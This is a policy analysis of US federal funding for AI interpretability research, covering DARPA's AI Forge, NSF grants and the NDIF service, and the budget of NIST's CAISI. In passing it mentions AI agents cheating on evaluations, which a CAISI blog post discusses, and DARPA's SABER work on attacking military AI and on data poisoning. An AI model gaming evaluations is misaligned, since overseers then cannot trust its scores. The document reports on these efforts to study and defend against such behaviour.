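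A fourth challenge, "Agentic AI Interpretability for Auditable Autonomy", is to explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions. The researcher would trace how the agent formed goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory. When a monitor detects odd behaviour, the researcher's tools should suggest testable causes. DARPA suggests collecting behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, or tracing a behaviour back to part of the training process. Anthropic did something similar when it traced Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian and Arabic to faulty training data.

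The last one, "Evaluation of AI Systems for Scientific Discovery", is mostly about a different subject, how to judge an AI system's scientific results when the system knows more than the experts judging it. A team might combine expert opinion with AI judges, test how reliable the judges are, and assemble evidence that other scientists can check. This work could establish whether an answer is right without anyone learning why the system gave it. So four of the 15 first-round challenges are clearly interpretability research, rather than the five that DARPA counted.

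### What changed in the second round

DARPA promised to revise the agenda every six months, and the forum's site already has the new headings. The site uses CAISI's new name, CAISSI, so this version probably dates from October or later.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Interpretability, control, robustness | The same three, plus assurance |
| Challenges in total | 15 | 9 |
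| Challenges under interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Their focus | Causes inside models, long-run failures, automated explanations, agents, AI-generated science | "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability" |
| Checking AI-generated science | Under interpretability | Under assurance |

DARPA has moved the checking of AI-generated science from interpretability to the new subject, assurance, which is about when people can justifiably trust a system. This makes the interpretability heading more accurate and leaves it with two of nine challenges (22%), down from four of 15 (27%) if the science challenge is left out of the earlier count. The difference is small, and DARPA has not said that it will divide the money by heading. A broad heading can also cover more work than a narrow one.

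The change in the question probably matters more. For the second round, GovSignals describes the aim of interpretability as detecting emerging failures early enough to act, then finding out what caused them and how to correct them. Causal research and the study of long-run failures fit this aim well. Automated explanation no longer has its own heading, though a team could propose it as a way of detecting failures. Research on how a model does something correctly, such as planning a rhyme, fits worst. Its defenders could reply that nobody can recognise a faulty mechanism without knowing what a working one looks like, but the Governing Council would probably not accept that argument from a team with 12 months to produce a demonstration.

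### The missing total

DARPA has published sizes for individual projects, but its launch statement, programme page and request for information for AI Forge do not state a total budget. Any total is therefore an assumption, and the project sizes only show what that total would buy.

| Invented total | Projects at $3 million | Projects at $1.5 million | Projects at $750,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3 | 6 | 13 |
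| $30 million | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| $100 million | 33 | 66 | 133 |

A real budget would buy somewhat fewer, because it would also have to pay Riverside Research and any computing that companies don't donate.

If DARPA's "several" awards a year means five to ten projects at the first round's cap, they would cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year. If a third of those projects were on interpretability, that would be two or three projects, worth $2.5 million to $5 million. This rough guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since the forum's page also lists ten other defence and intelligence bodies as sponsors, without giving any sums. But "several" would have to mean far more awards for the spending to reach $100 million.

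Even the upper end of this guess, $15 million, is only about a third of one per cent of DARPA's fiscal 2026 budget. According to DARPA, Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for that year, and the White House requested $5.039 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of $717 million, or 17%. DARPA could therefore pay for AI Forge many times over without Congress adding a line for it, but a programme this small could also end without outsiders noticing from the budget totals.

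Any budget line for interpretability would appear in the Pentagon's justification books, which divide its budget request into programmes and projects. The fiscal 2026 edition came out on 30 June 2025, about three weeks before the Action Plan, so it could not reflect the plan's recommendation. It introduced a line for DARPA's basic research called "Emerging Opportunities", for which the White House requested $360.5 million. *Emerging Opportunities*, a summary on the federal contract tracking site HigherGov, mentions AI assurance, trusted algorithmic decision-making and AI reasoning under this line, but not interpretability or AI Forge. The line also funds research on materials, microelectronics and battlefield medicine.

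According to HigherGov, this line combines and expands work that DARPA had been funding under other headings. The budget table shows zero for every year before 2026, which makes the $360.5 million look like new money. If a future edition has an entry for AI Forge, a reader would need to check whether that sum came from somewhere else.

The fiscal 2027 budget books are the first that could give AI Forge its own entry. Until Congress passes a full-year law, that entry would show only what the White House requested. The current stopgap law normally blocks new programmes, but AI Forge can probably continue because DARPA launched it and held its first call for proposals before fiscal 2026 ended.

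### DARPA's other work on reliable AI

DARPA was interested in interpretability long before the Action Plan, and ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its current programmes on AI reliability could count towards the White House priority, though most of their work is on other questions.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024) opened for proposals on 4 June 2024, more than a year before the Action Plan. The program concerns mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do. Some teams develop theories that predict the outputs of transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, with formal bounds on performance. Others test those theories, according to *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* by Kitware, the software company that leads the testing.

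Only part of AI Quantified is interpretability. Some of the theory work qualifies, because deriving a guarantee from the way a transformer processes information reveals something about why the model behaves as it does. Most of the testing applies statistics to a model's answers, which can show how often the model fails but not why. Counting the whole programme would therefore greatly overstate what DARPA spends on interpretability.

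DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) funds teams to look for ways to attack AI systems in military use, so that the Pentagon can find weaknesses before an enemy does. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems, a defence contractor, $3.9 million for this work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). A separate notice that month, GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), lists an award of $4,699,075. If these are two contracts, as the different amounts suggest, they total $8.6 million, close to the cost of six AI Forge projects at the first round's cap. Almost none of this money is for interpretability. A successful attack may reveal something about a model's inner workings,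 but the contractors' job is to find vulnerabilities.

Researchers whose interpretability projects fit none of AI Forge's challenges could also apply to a general call for proposals from the office that runs it. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice of the call, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, includes "trustworthy, understandable AI" for the military among the office's aims. Their proposals would compete with everything else the office funds.

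### Is a defence agency a good home for this research?

The best argument for DARPA is its speed. At an event on AI and biology in December 2024, it made 42 same-day awards of up to $300,000 each, worth $6.3 million in total (DARPA, 2024), whereas NSF's outside peer review takes months. DARPA's programme managers also have more freedom to start something new. Congress limits cuts to NSF directorates to 5%, and although NSF has breached that limit, it still makes it awkward for NSF to fund a new field at another's expense.

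AI Forge has not shown that speed so far. The workshop came six months after the Action Plan, and the launch came ten months after it. Part of the delay comes from the program's design, which required DARPA to bring in NSF, CAISI, a nonprofit, eight companies and many agencies before the first university could apply. This may help later, because each new round can use the same forum.

The White House wants DARPA's budget to grow by 17% in fiscal 2027 and NSF's to fall by more than half. If Congress agreed to both, DARPA would have more money than NSF, which had twice DARPA's budget in 2026. Congress is unlikely to agree to the NSF cut, but an interpretability programme is still safer in an agency that the White House is trying to expand.

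DARPA plans for the results of these projects to be public, despite the common worry that military-funded research will be secret. It classes the research as fundamental and wants teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and modify the code. A hospital could then use a method for tracing an agent's mistakes, which would be as useful there as in the navy.

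The length of the projects is a greater concern. Marge argues that the market will not produce AI that the military can trust, and DARPA wants AI Forge to support foundational work that companies neglect. In interpretability, companies mainly neglect slow research. Anthropic's team now wants results immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and AI Forge projects last 12 months. DARPA is therefore offering universities roughly the same time horizon that company teams have just adopted, so the long effort to explain models completely has no sponsor at universities or companies.

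DARPA could reply that companies don't test their systems against military needs, so the work is different even if the timetable is similar. That is convincing for some of the agenda, such as accountability after a failure in combat, but less so for explaining why agents fail over long tasks, because every company that sells agents has a commercial reason to find out. It also doesn't address what happens after the 12 months. Teams may submit revised ideas in later rounds, but only if they match the challenges at that time.

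The companies' role in the forum is another source of tension. DARPA tells them that participating will build their credibility in national security and help them shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. Marge's chart places them on a scientific advisory board. Universities would gain from advisers who know the newest models well. But the companies sell those models to the government, and some of the research is meant to show officials where such models fail. A company adviser has no obvious reason to promote a project that would make the company's product look bad. DARPA and NSF lead the council that approves the projects, which gives some protection.

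Each university may submit only one abstract per round, covering one challenge, however many strong interpretability groups it has. An interpretability group therefore has to beat colleagues in control, robustness and now assurance before DARPA sees its idea. The rule serves DARPA's aim of spreading participation and limits the reading to about 130 abstracts, but it probably works against interpretability, because few departments treat it as their main strength in national security.

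Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Others can take part, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must complete extra forms, upload identity documents and get approval before the pitch phase. Such checks are normal in defence research, but foreign students make up a large share of doctoral students in American computer science departments. Some groups will accept the paperwork for a $1.5 million project, while others will leave international students off the team.

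AI Forge would suit a group with a promising method that needs computing power and a realistic test. It is much less suited to training new researchers or to questions that may take years to answer. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 would see about ten revisions of the agenda before graduating, if the programme lasted that long. The first revision has already cut the interpretability headings from five to two.

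## What does the National Science Foundation spend on interpretability?

NSF probably spends about $10 million a year on interpretability, or between 1% and 2% of its reported AI spending. NSF doesn't publish a figure for interpretability, and the true amount could easily be half or twice this estimate. The estimate combines an outside count of NSF grants from fiscal 2018 to 2022 with the agency's later AI totals and one large award from 2024.

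### What the AI total counts

NSF says on its website that it invests over $700 million a year in AI. Its budget documents list $636 million for 2024 and $965 million for 2025. *Trust Issues*, an earlier analysis of NSF's grants by the Federation of American Scientists, used a figure of nearly $800 million.

All of these totals include much more than research on AI itself. In its fiscal 2027 request, the National Science Foundation divides its AI work into research, education and infrastructure. Research ranges from the theory of machine learning to uses of AI in farming, transport and health. Education covers training for AI researchers and AI tools that help people learn other subjects. Infrastructure means computing, datasets and places to test AI systems. NSF's totals for different topics overlap, so it can count a grant for designing proteins with machine learning under both AI and biotechnology.

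The AI total rose by $330 million, or 52%, between 2024 and 2025, although NSF's whole budget shrank slightly. NSF must have taken money from other fields, counted more of its existing work as AI, or both. In a bulletin, NSF listed two large commitments from the summer of 2025, $100 million for AI institutes and $75 million for a project to build open AI models for science. These explain some of the rise, but only about half of it even if NSF booked both in full that year.

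For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting NSF's AI funding by 32% from the 2025 total of $965 million. The remaining $655 million would still be slightly more than the 2024 total, and AI's share of the agency's budget would rise from 10.9% to 16.5%.

NSF had requested the same $655.23 million for AI the year before, so the White House's priority changed the wording of the request but not the amount. The fiscal 2026 request listed "explainability and robustness", and the fiscal 2027 request listed "interpretability, control and robustness", the Action Plan's three subjects.

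NSF has no separate budget line for interpretability because of how it chooses and counts its grants. It mostly chooses among the proposals it receives, so nobody decides beforehand how much should go to interpretability. Afterwards, it adds up its spending on a few topics that the administration follows closely, such as AI, quantum science and nanotechnology. To do the same for interpretability, officials would have to decide how to count a grant that aims to make a medical model both more accurate and easier to explain.

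### Ordinary grants, institutes and computing time

Most interpretability researchers who get NSF money probably get it through Future Computing Research, the agency's main competition for computer science proposals. The *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026*, from Granted AI, which sells grant-writing tools, lists awards of up to $1 million over four years, with typical projects receiving $150,000 to $250,000 a year. A typical award might support one or two doctoral students and some of a professor's time. Interpretability groups compete for these awards with researchers in every other part of computing, including networks, algorithms and robotics.

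The National AI Research Institutes are much larger. NSF began the programme in fiscal 2019, and each institute brings together several universities and outside partners to do basic AI research, apply AI to a practical problem and train students. An institute can do interpretability research as part of its basic work, but most have their own subject, and recent ones range from materials discovery to science education. The Federation of American Scientists found that one institute in a group of seven was devoted to trustworthy AI. For fiscal 2027, NSF wants new investments in the programme to go to AI for science and to combinations of AI and quantum computing. It already funds an MIT-led institute for AI and fundamental physics, which it renewed in 2026 for another five years, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* (2026).

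Researchers can also apply for computing time, datasets, software and models instead of cash through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress set aside $30 million for the NAIRR pilot in fiscal 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students have used it since 2024. If the $30 million served 600 teams equally in one year, each would get $50,000 worth of help. That is useful for running experiments on a medium-sized open model, but small compared with the cost of studying the largest ones. NSF does not say how many of the teams work on interpretability, so an estimate of its interpretability spending cannot safely include any of the $30 million.

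The $75 million project on open models could matter more in the long run, because it would give interpretability researchers more open models to study. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, leads the project, and the chipmaker NVIDIA is adding $77 million. But the project's purpose is to help scientists use AI in their own fields, so its budget is not interpretability spending.

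### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NSF's clearest investment in interpretability is a $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service for studying the internals of large open models. Northeastern University runs NDIF, and David Bau, a computer scientist there, leads it. Northeastern University (2024) reported the award on 2 May 2024, more than a year before the Action Plan.

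The service addresses university researchers' lack of hardware for studying the largest language models. These models have more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and few university groups have enough graphics processors to load one. Commercial services return only a model's answers, so researchers who want to change its internals would otherwise need their own machines.

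NDIF keeps open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop using NNsight, a free software library built by the same team. The program might run a model on a sentence, pause halfway through the calculations, replace one list of internal numbers with another and then continue. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how NNsight first records these instructions as an "intervention graph", a map of the requested operations and how they depend on one another, and then sends the graph to NDIF. The service inserts the operations into the model's normal calculations and returns the results. Because each user sends only a small set of instructions, many people can share one loaded copy of a model that none of them could afford to run alone.

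A university team could use NDIF to run experiments like Anthropic's on the rhyming couplet, but on an open model rather than Claude. The team would still need a way to translate the activations into English. NDIF provides access to the model but does not pay the salaries of the researchers who use it.

HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that the grant runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.19 million, up from $1.61 million at the start. AI Analytics explains that NSF's award data list the amount committed so far separately from the intended total, so the gap between $6.19 million and the announced $9 million is not evidence of a cut. NSF had about $2.8 million left to commit in August 2025 and may have committed it since. The grant survived the wave of cancellations in spring 2025, and by April 2026 NDIF was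 offering free remote access to its models.

A search can easily miss interpretability spending. The award's official description refers to "inscrutable" systems, their "internal workings" and software that inspects and modifies a model's computations, but it doesn't contain the words "interpretability" or "explainability". Searching NSF's awards for either term would therefore miss this one, even though it is almost entirely about interpretability. A count limited to AI research programmes could miss it too, because the money came from the office that pays for scientific computing.

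### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In 2023, NSF and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme for making AI systems safer. They planned to spend about $20 million on it, and NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that year. In one project, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois set out to develop algorithms that test whether an AI program stays within safety limits under many conditions.

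Some teams in the programme may look inside models, but the programme as a whole belongs under robustness. Its $10.9 million is more than NSF's computer science directorate seems to spend on interpretability in a year, so counting the programme as interpretability could make NSF appear to have doubled its effort.

NSF does not appear to have opened a new competition under this name since the Action Plan. The AI chapters of its last two budget requests do not mention the programme, although existing projects may still be running. The programme would have been an obvious way to pursue the White House's priority, since it covered much of the same research and NSF had already recruited reviewers for it.

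### Counting the grants

The Federation of American Scientists seems to have published the only count of NSF's interpretability grants. Its analysts searched NSF's public award database for grants from the computer science directorate between fiscal 2018 and 2022. They used nine terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "computer vision", plus common abbreviations. The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, and many had little to do with AI.

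The analysts then drew 100 grants at random from each year and read their titles and abstracts. They excluded those not about AI and sorted the rest by main aim, such as improving what AI can do, applying it to another science, or making it interpretable. If a grant seemed to have several aims, they recorded a second and a third. A grant to find out which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm score it highly would count as interpretability, as would a grant to design a new kind of model that is easier to understand from the start.

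By this method, interpretability received about 2% of the directorate's AI grant money, with no substantial growth over the five years. Robustness and safety received about 6%.

The 2% figure is rough, as the analysts warned. If half of the 500 sampled grants were really about AI, 2% is about five grants, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to almost 5%. The sorting also relied on abstracts, which researchers write in terms they expect reviewers to like.

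Applying the shares to recent budgets gives results that depend heavily on the definition. The directorate had $342 million for AI in 2024. NSF's AI chapter gives no breakdown for 2025, but the directorate would have had about $520 million if it kept its 2024 share of the total.

| What counts as interpretability | Share of AI money | 2024 ($ millions) | 2025 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants with interpretability as the main aim | 2% | 7 | 10 |
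| Also grants with interpretability as a lesser aim | about 3% | 10 | 16 |
| Main aim is interpretability or robustness | 8% | 27 | 42 |
| Any grant partly about trustworthy AI, including fairness and privacy | 18% | 62 | 94 |

The 3% is an estimate, not a figure published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation found that trustworthy AI as a whole rose from between 10% and 15% of the money to about 18% when it also counted secondary aims. The estimate is based on the assumption that interpretability would rise by about the same proportion.

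The 2024 column is safer because part of the 2025 increase may come from NSF counting more of its biology and engineering as AI, which would not raise spending on interpretability. The first two rows for 2024 give $7 million to $10 million. The Deep Inference Fabric came after the sample, and its $9 million over four years adds about $2.25 million a year, for a total of $9 million to $12 million.

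The real figure may be higher. Interpretability has become much more popular since 2022, and reviewers have probably seen more proposals about it. The count also left out NSF's other directorates, which had $293 million of AI money in 2024. Each 1% of that spent on interpretability would add about $3 million. But NSF made far fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than in earlier years, and its table still has no AI total for that year. The drop in grants could well have offset any increase from interpretability's growing popularity.

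The average NSF research grant in fiscal 2025 paid $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in all. At that size, the directorate's narrow total of $7 million would fund only about a dozen new grants a year, across every kind of AI system. Much of the work in the 2018 to 2022 sample must have concerned older and smaller systems, because large language models had barely reached the public by the end of that period. Spending on the unpredictability of large language models, the problem that worries the White House, is presumably lower than any figure in the table.

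An official asked about "interpretability, control and robustness" together could truthfully cite the $27 million in the 8% row, although most of it is for robustness.

The Federation of American Scientists used its count to argue that NSF should run more focused programmes on problems of this kind and make them a significant part of its AI budget. At the time, dedicated programmes, including Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, totalled only about $20 million a year. The objection is that NSF's strength lies in letting researchers choose their own questions. A fixed sum for a small field can go to weak proposals in a year with few strong ones, and it gives applicants a reason to add the favoured term to their abstracts. This objection is weaker for a programme of $10 million or $20 million, which a growing field could absorb, than for the much larger sums NSF has set aside for other uses of AI.

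### What NSF has added since the Action Plan

NSF's new AI money since July 2025 has gone mostly to computing, data and AI for other sciences. Besides expanding the AI institutes and NAIRR, NSF promised a partnership on language models for science and facilities for testing AI systems, according to *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*. Stone was running the agency at the time. The testing facilities come closest to interpretability, but they are meant to evaluate systems rather than explain them.

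Later announcements followed the Genesis Mission. Stone announced $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories that scientists can program remotely. That is $100 million a year, about ten times what NSF probably spends on interpretability. NSF also published a letter encouraging researchers to align their proposals with the Genesis Mission. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested the same type of letter for trustworthy AI, which would have cost NSF almost nothing. In 2026 the agency added a call for work on scientific datasets and a plan for regional computing hubs.

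NSF does not appear to have issued any call of its own devoted to interpretability since July 2025. It did issue one jointly with DARPA, called AI Forge, but the winners do not receive ordinary NSF grants. Researchers can still propose interpretability work to NSF's general computer science competition.

NSF's contribution to AI Forge is mostly unknown. NSF gave no figure for its share in its announcement, and GovSignals lists none for any sponsor. Officials have not said how many NSF staff work on the programme. NSF's visible contributions are its role in leading the programme and its long experience of dealing with universities.

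Any NSF money for AI Forge may come from the agency's technology and partnerships directorate, since its head, Erwin Gianchandani, spoke for NSF at the launch rather than the head of computer science. That directorate gained money in NSF's 2026 spending plan while the older research directorates lost it, so it could more easily afford a share. If NSF paid half of the $7.5 million to $15 million a year that AI Forge might cost, and a third of that went to interpretability, NSF's interpretability spending through AI Forge would be $1.3 million to $2.5 million a year. That is roughly what NSF already spends on the Deep Inference Fabric, but interpretability groups could apply for the AI Forge money only with projects that suit the defence agencies.

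## What money does CAISI hold?

CAISI could spend up to about $10 million in fiscal 2026, roughly what NSF probably spends on interpretability alone. Neither Congress nor NIST has reserved any of that money for interpretability, and CAISI does not appear to have a team working on it. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress for $27 million, and almost all of the increase would go to testing more AI models.

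### A floor, a ceiling and one line in the law

Congress first funded the centre in fiscal 2024, when it allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up what was then the AI Safety Institute. A continuing resolution covered all of fiscal 2025 and set no new sum for the centre. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's existing AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

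NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, sent to Congress in spring 2026, gives the resulting AI budget. A dash in the table means there is no separate figure.

| Fiscal year | All AI work at NIST ($ millions) | Posts for AI work | CAISI ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | up to 10 |
| 2025 | 51.0 | 81 | – |
| 2026 | 56.0 | 93 | up to 10 |
| 2027, request | 73.0 | 127 | 27 |
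| 2027, House committee | – | – | up to 15 |

The $10 million is part of the $55 million that Congress provided for NIST's AI work in 2026.

The floor applies to NIST's AI work as a whole, so NIST could meet it with benchmarks for factory robots. Under the ceiling, NIST may not give CAISI more than $10 million for this expansion without going back to the committees, but CAISI isn't guaranteed any money. NIST could have followed both instructions by giving the centre $1 million and spending $54 million on AI in its other laboratories.

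Neither sum is in the law itself. The act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's laboratories a single sum of $1,249 million. It then orders NIST to spend $405 million of that on the earmarked projects listed in the explanatory statement, which makes the list legally binding. Congress did not write a similar clause for AI.

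NIST's laboratory money also has no spending deadline, so the floor determines how much NIST must set aside for AI, not how much it must spend in a given year. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI and committed $38.2 million, leaving a quarter unused. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, with most of the difference coming from money left over from 2025.

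Congress asked agencies for spend plans within 45 days of the law, or by early March 2026. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST's plan was overdue in March and still under review in mid-June. CAISI was therefore probably working without a settled budget more than eight months into the fiscal year.

### The request for 2027

The White House asked for $17.0 million more for AI at NIST in fiscal 2027, an increase of 30%. AI was the only laboratory programme it wanted to expand. NIST's laboratory budget would fall 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the other laboratory programmes would lose about $132 million in total. Quantum research and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their funding. Under this request, the increase for CAISI would come entirely from other NIST research.

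NIST has published two totals for the centre, $27 million in its budget submission and $28 million in slides by Gates and Szakal. The $27 million figure is the better one, because the slides seem to count an inflation adjustment twice. NIST added $0.947 million to its whole AI budget for rising costs and asked for another $16.053 million to expand CAISI. If CAISI's 2026 budget was exactly $10 million and NIST assigned it the whole adjustment, the centre would start 2027 with $10.947 million, which rounds to the "existing base of $11 million" in the submission. Adding $16.053 million gives exactly $27 million. The slides instead add $17.0 million, which includes the adjustment, to a base that already contains it.

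About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models to find out what they can do, where they are weak and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

NIST cited the AI Action Plan to justify the expansion, but only on speeding up innovation, getting other countries to adopt American AI and staying ahead of foreign competitors. It did not cite the plan's recommendation on interpretability, and the word "interpretability" does not appear in its justification.

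The budget submission also breaks the $16.1 million down by type of expense:

| Expense | Sum ($ millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for 34 new posts | 5.1 | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 | 18% |
| Other services from outside the government | 2.1 | 13% |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 1.9 | 12% |
| Equipment | 1.8 | 11% |
| Grants | 0.8 | 5% |
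| Everything else | 1.3 | 8% |

The new posts include five AI research scientists, five specialists in AI evaluations and two in offensive cyber operations. None has interpretability in its job title. The research scientists could still work on it, but NIST measures the expansion by the number of evaluation reports it publishes. With the extra money, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it. Those targets give managers a reason to assign new scientists to reports rather than to slow studies of why a model behaves as it does.

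### What Congress has offered

Supporters of the centre lobbied the House before it wrote its bill. On 21 April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations sent a letter to the four senior members who oversee the spending bill (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, the software company Workday and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. They asked Congress to fully fund NIST's work on AI "innovation, interpretability, testing, security, and evaluation" and to raise the 2026 amounts.

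This is a rare request to appropriators that specifically names interpretability as work to fund at NIST. But the signatories gave no figure for interpretability or CAISI, and they treated interpretability as work NIST already does. They also described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, although the explanatory statement only permits the allocation.

The following month the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for CAISI's research, standards and testing. That is 50% more than in 2026 but just over half of what the White House requested. The committee did not mention interpretability.

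The committee also gave the centre more work. NIST would have to use some of the $15 million to run a grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. It would also have 180 days to write a voluntary framework for the security of AI systems and publish guidance on the risks of open-source models. The committee did not say how much of the $15 million should go to the chip grants, so the centre could end up with less for its own research than it had in 2026.

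The rest of the House bill makes the ceiling hard to reach. It would cut NIST's laboratory budget to $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested. It would also require NIST to keep quantum research at its 2026 level of $90 million or more, $28 million above the request. The committee set no minimum for AI. NIST would therefore have to fund CAISI's increase from a smaller budget, with less room to shift money.

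The Senate Appropriations Committee gave no sum for CAISI in the opening of its November explanatory statement or in its bill summary. If the final law follows the 2026 pattern, negotiators will set the centre's share in a sentence of the joint statement. Until then, the stopgap law keeps CAISI near its 2026 rate, or about $2 million for the 72 days to 11 December.

A separate bill would put the centre into law for the first time. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in June. It would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, so the appropriations committees could still give the centre less.

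Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. The gap between the two sums reflects how unsettled the centre's job is. A small office that publishes a few evaluations a year might need $20 million, while one that tests every advanced model before release would need much more. Obernolte is also drafting a wider bill that would combine the centre's legal status with limits on state AI laws. Those limits are far more contentious, so the bill's prospects may depend on them rather than on support for the centre.

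### What the centre does with its money

NIST does not publish CAISI's staff numbers. NIST's AI budget is about $600,000 per post, including equipment and contracts, so $11 million would support around 18 posts. This is a rough guess, but the Associated Press also called the division "tiny" in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News.

CAISI's staff mostly evaluate models, and they also help write security guidelines and voluntary standards. One recent assessment covered GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Voluntary agreements with developers let the staff test models before their public release. The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024.

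Evaluating models can lead to interpretability work. A post on the centre's research blog discusses AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and a tester who suspects cheating has to work out how the model got its score. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so CAISI could study its internals without the developer's consent. CAISI's staff may do some interpretability work while preparing an assessment. But NIST lists no team, project or product devoted to interpretability, and by any reasonable count the centre's spending on it is a small part of $10 million.

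CAISI does not seem to run a research grant programme either. NIST's grants for AI, quantum science and biotechnology came to $11.6 million in fiscal 2025, but its accounts do not show how much of that CAISI awarded. The requested increase includes $0.8 million for grants, enough for one average NSF research grant and part of a second. The House committee's chip programme would be the centre's first clear grant competition, but it is unrelated to interpretability.

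That leaves AI Forge as the centre's main link to the White House's priority. DARPA and NSF lead the programme and choose the projects, and CAISI collaborates. None of the three has reported a financial contribution from CAISI, and NIST's 2027 request, which went to Congress about two months before the launch, includes no money marked for the programme. CAISI probably contributes staff time and knowledge of testing, which could be useful because AI Forge teams must show that their methods work on realistic tasks and the centre has experience designing such tests.

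CAISI's agreements with developers might help interpretability more than its budget does, because they give it a working relationship with the companies that own the strongest closed models. However, the agreements are voluntary, and testing a model's answers does not require access to its activations. A developer would have to agree to much more before an AI Forge team could study its models' activations through CAISI.

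### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day after AI Forge was launched. The order sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The government then asks developers whose models cross a secret threshold to give it access for up to 30 days before they release the models to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

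NIST has a smaller role. It is one of the agencies to be consulted on the benchmarks, according to the American National Standards Institute's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The order does not define the criteria for choosing the partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish them. The order could have made CAISI the government's main tester of advanced models, but it gave the deciding authority to an intelligence agency.

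The centre's official duties have hardly changed since the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. Apart from the switch to "SI", the list on NIST's page now is almost word for word the one that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reproduced at the time, and it still refers to unclassified evaluations. CAISI may have taken on more in practice, but the details would be in the testing framework, which the White House finished in August and did not release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

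The order came with no money. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the work subject to available appropriations, the standard wording for telling agencies to pay from the budgets they have. The 2027 request had already gone to Congress, so its $27 million did not allow for the new process. The more time CAISI's staff spend on the benchmarks, the less they have for AI Forge and their own research.

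The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). It also reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If the centre doesn't resume publishing, NIST will miss the target it used to justify the increase to Congress, because the target counts only published reports.

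## How much new money does the priority carry?

Congress has not appropriated any money specifically for interpretability since the White House made it a priority in July 2025. Agencies will probably still spend more on it, mainly through AI Forge, because they can move money they already have. The increase is likely to be between $0.5 million and $19 million a year, with a best guess of $2.5 million to $5 million. At most about $6 million of the $19 million could be new money, and only under generous assumptions.

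Those estimates depend partly on whether anyone besides DARPA, NSF and CAISI has money for interpretability. The most likely candidates are the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the recipients of funds from a large budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025.

### Energy and the intelligence agencies

The Energy Department had about $560 million for AI research in fiscal 2025, more than DARPA and NIST combined, according to the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the National Science and Technology Council's annual tally of federal spending on computing research. The department also leads the Genesis Mission. The order that launched the mission builds on the AI Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing with Kratsios.

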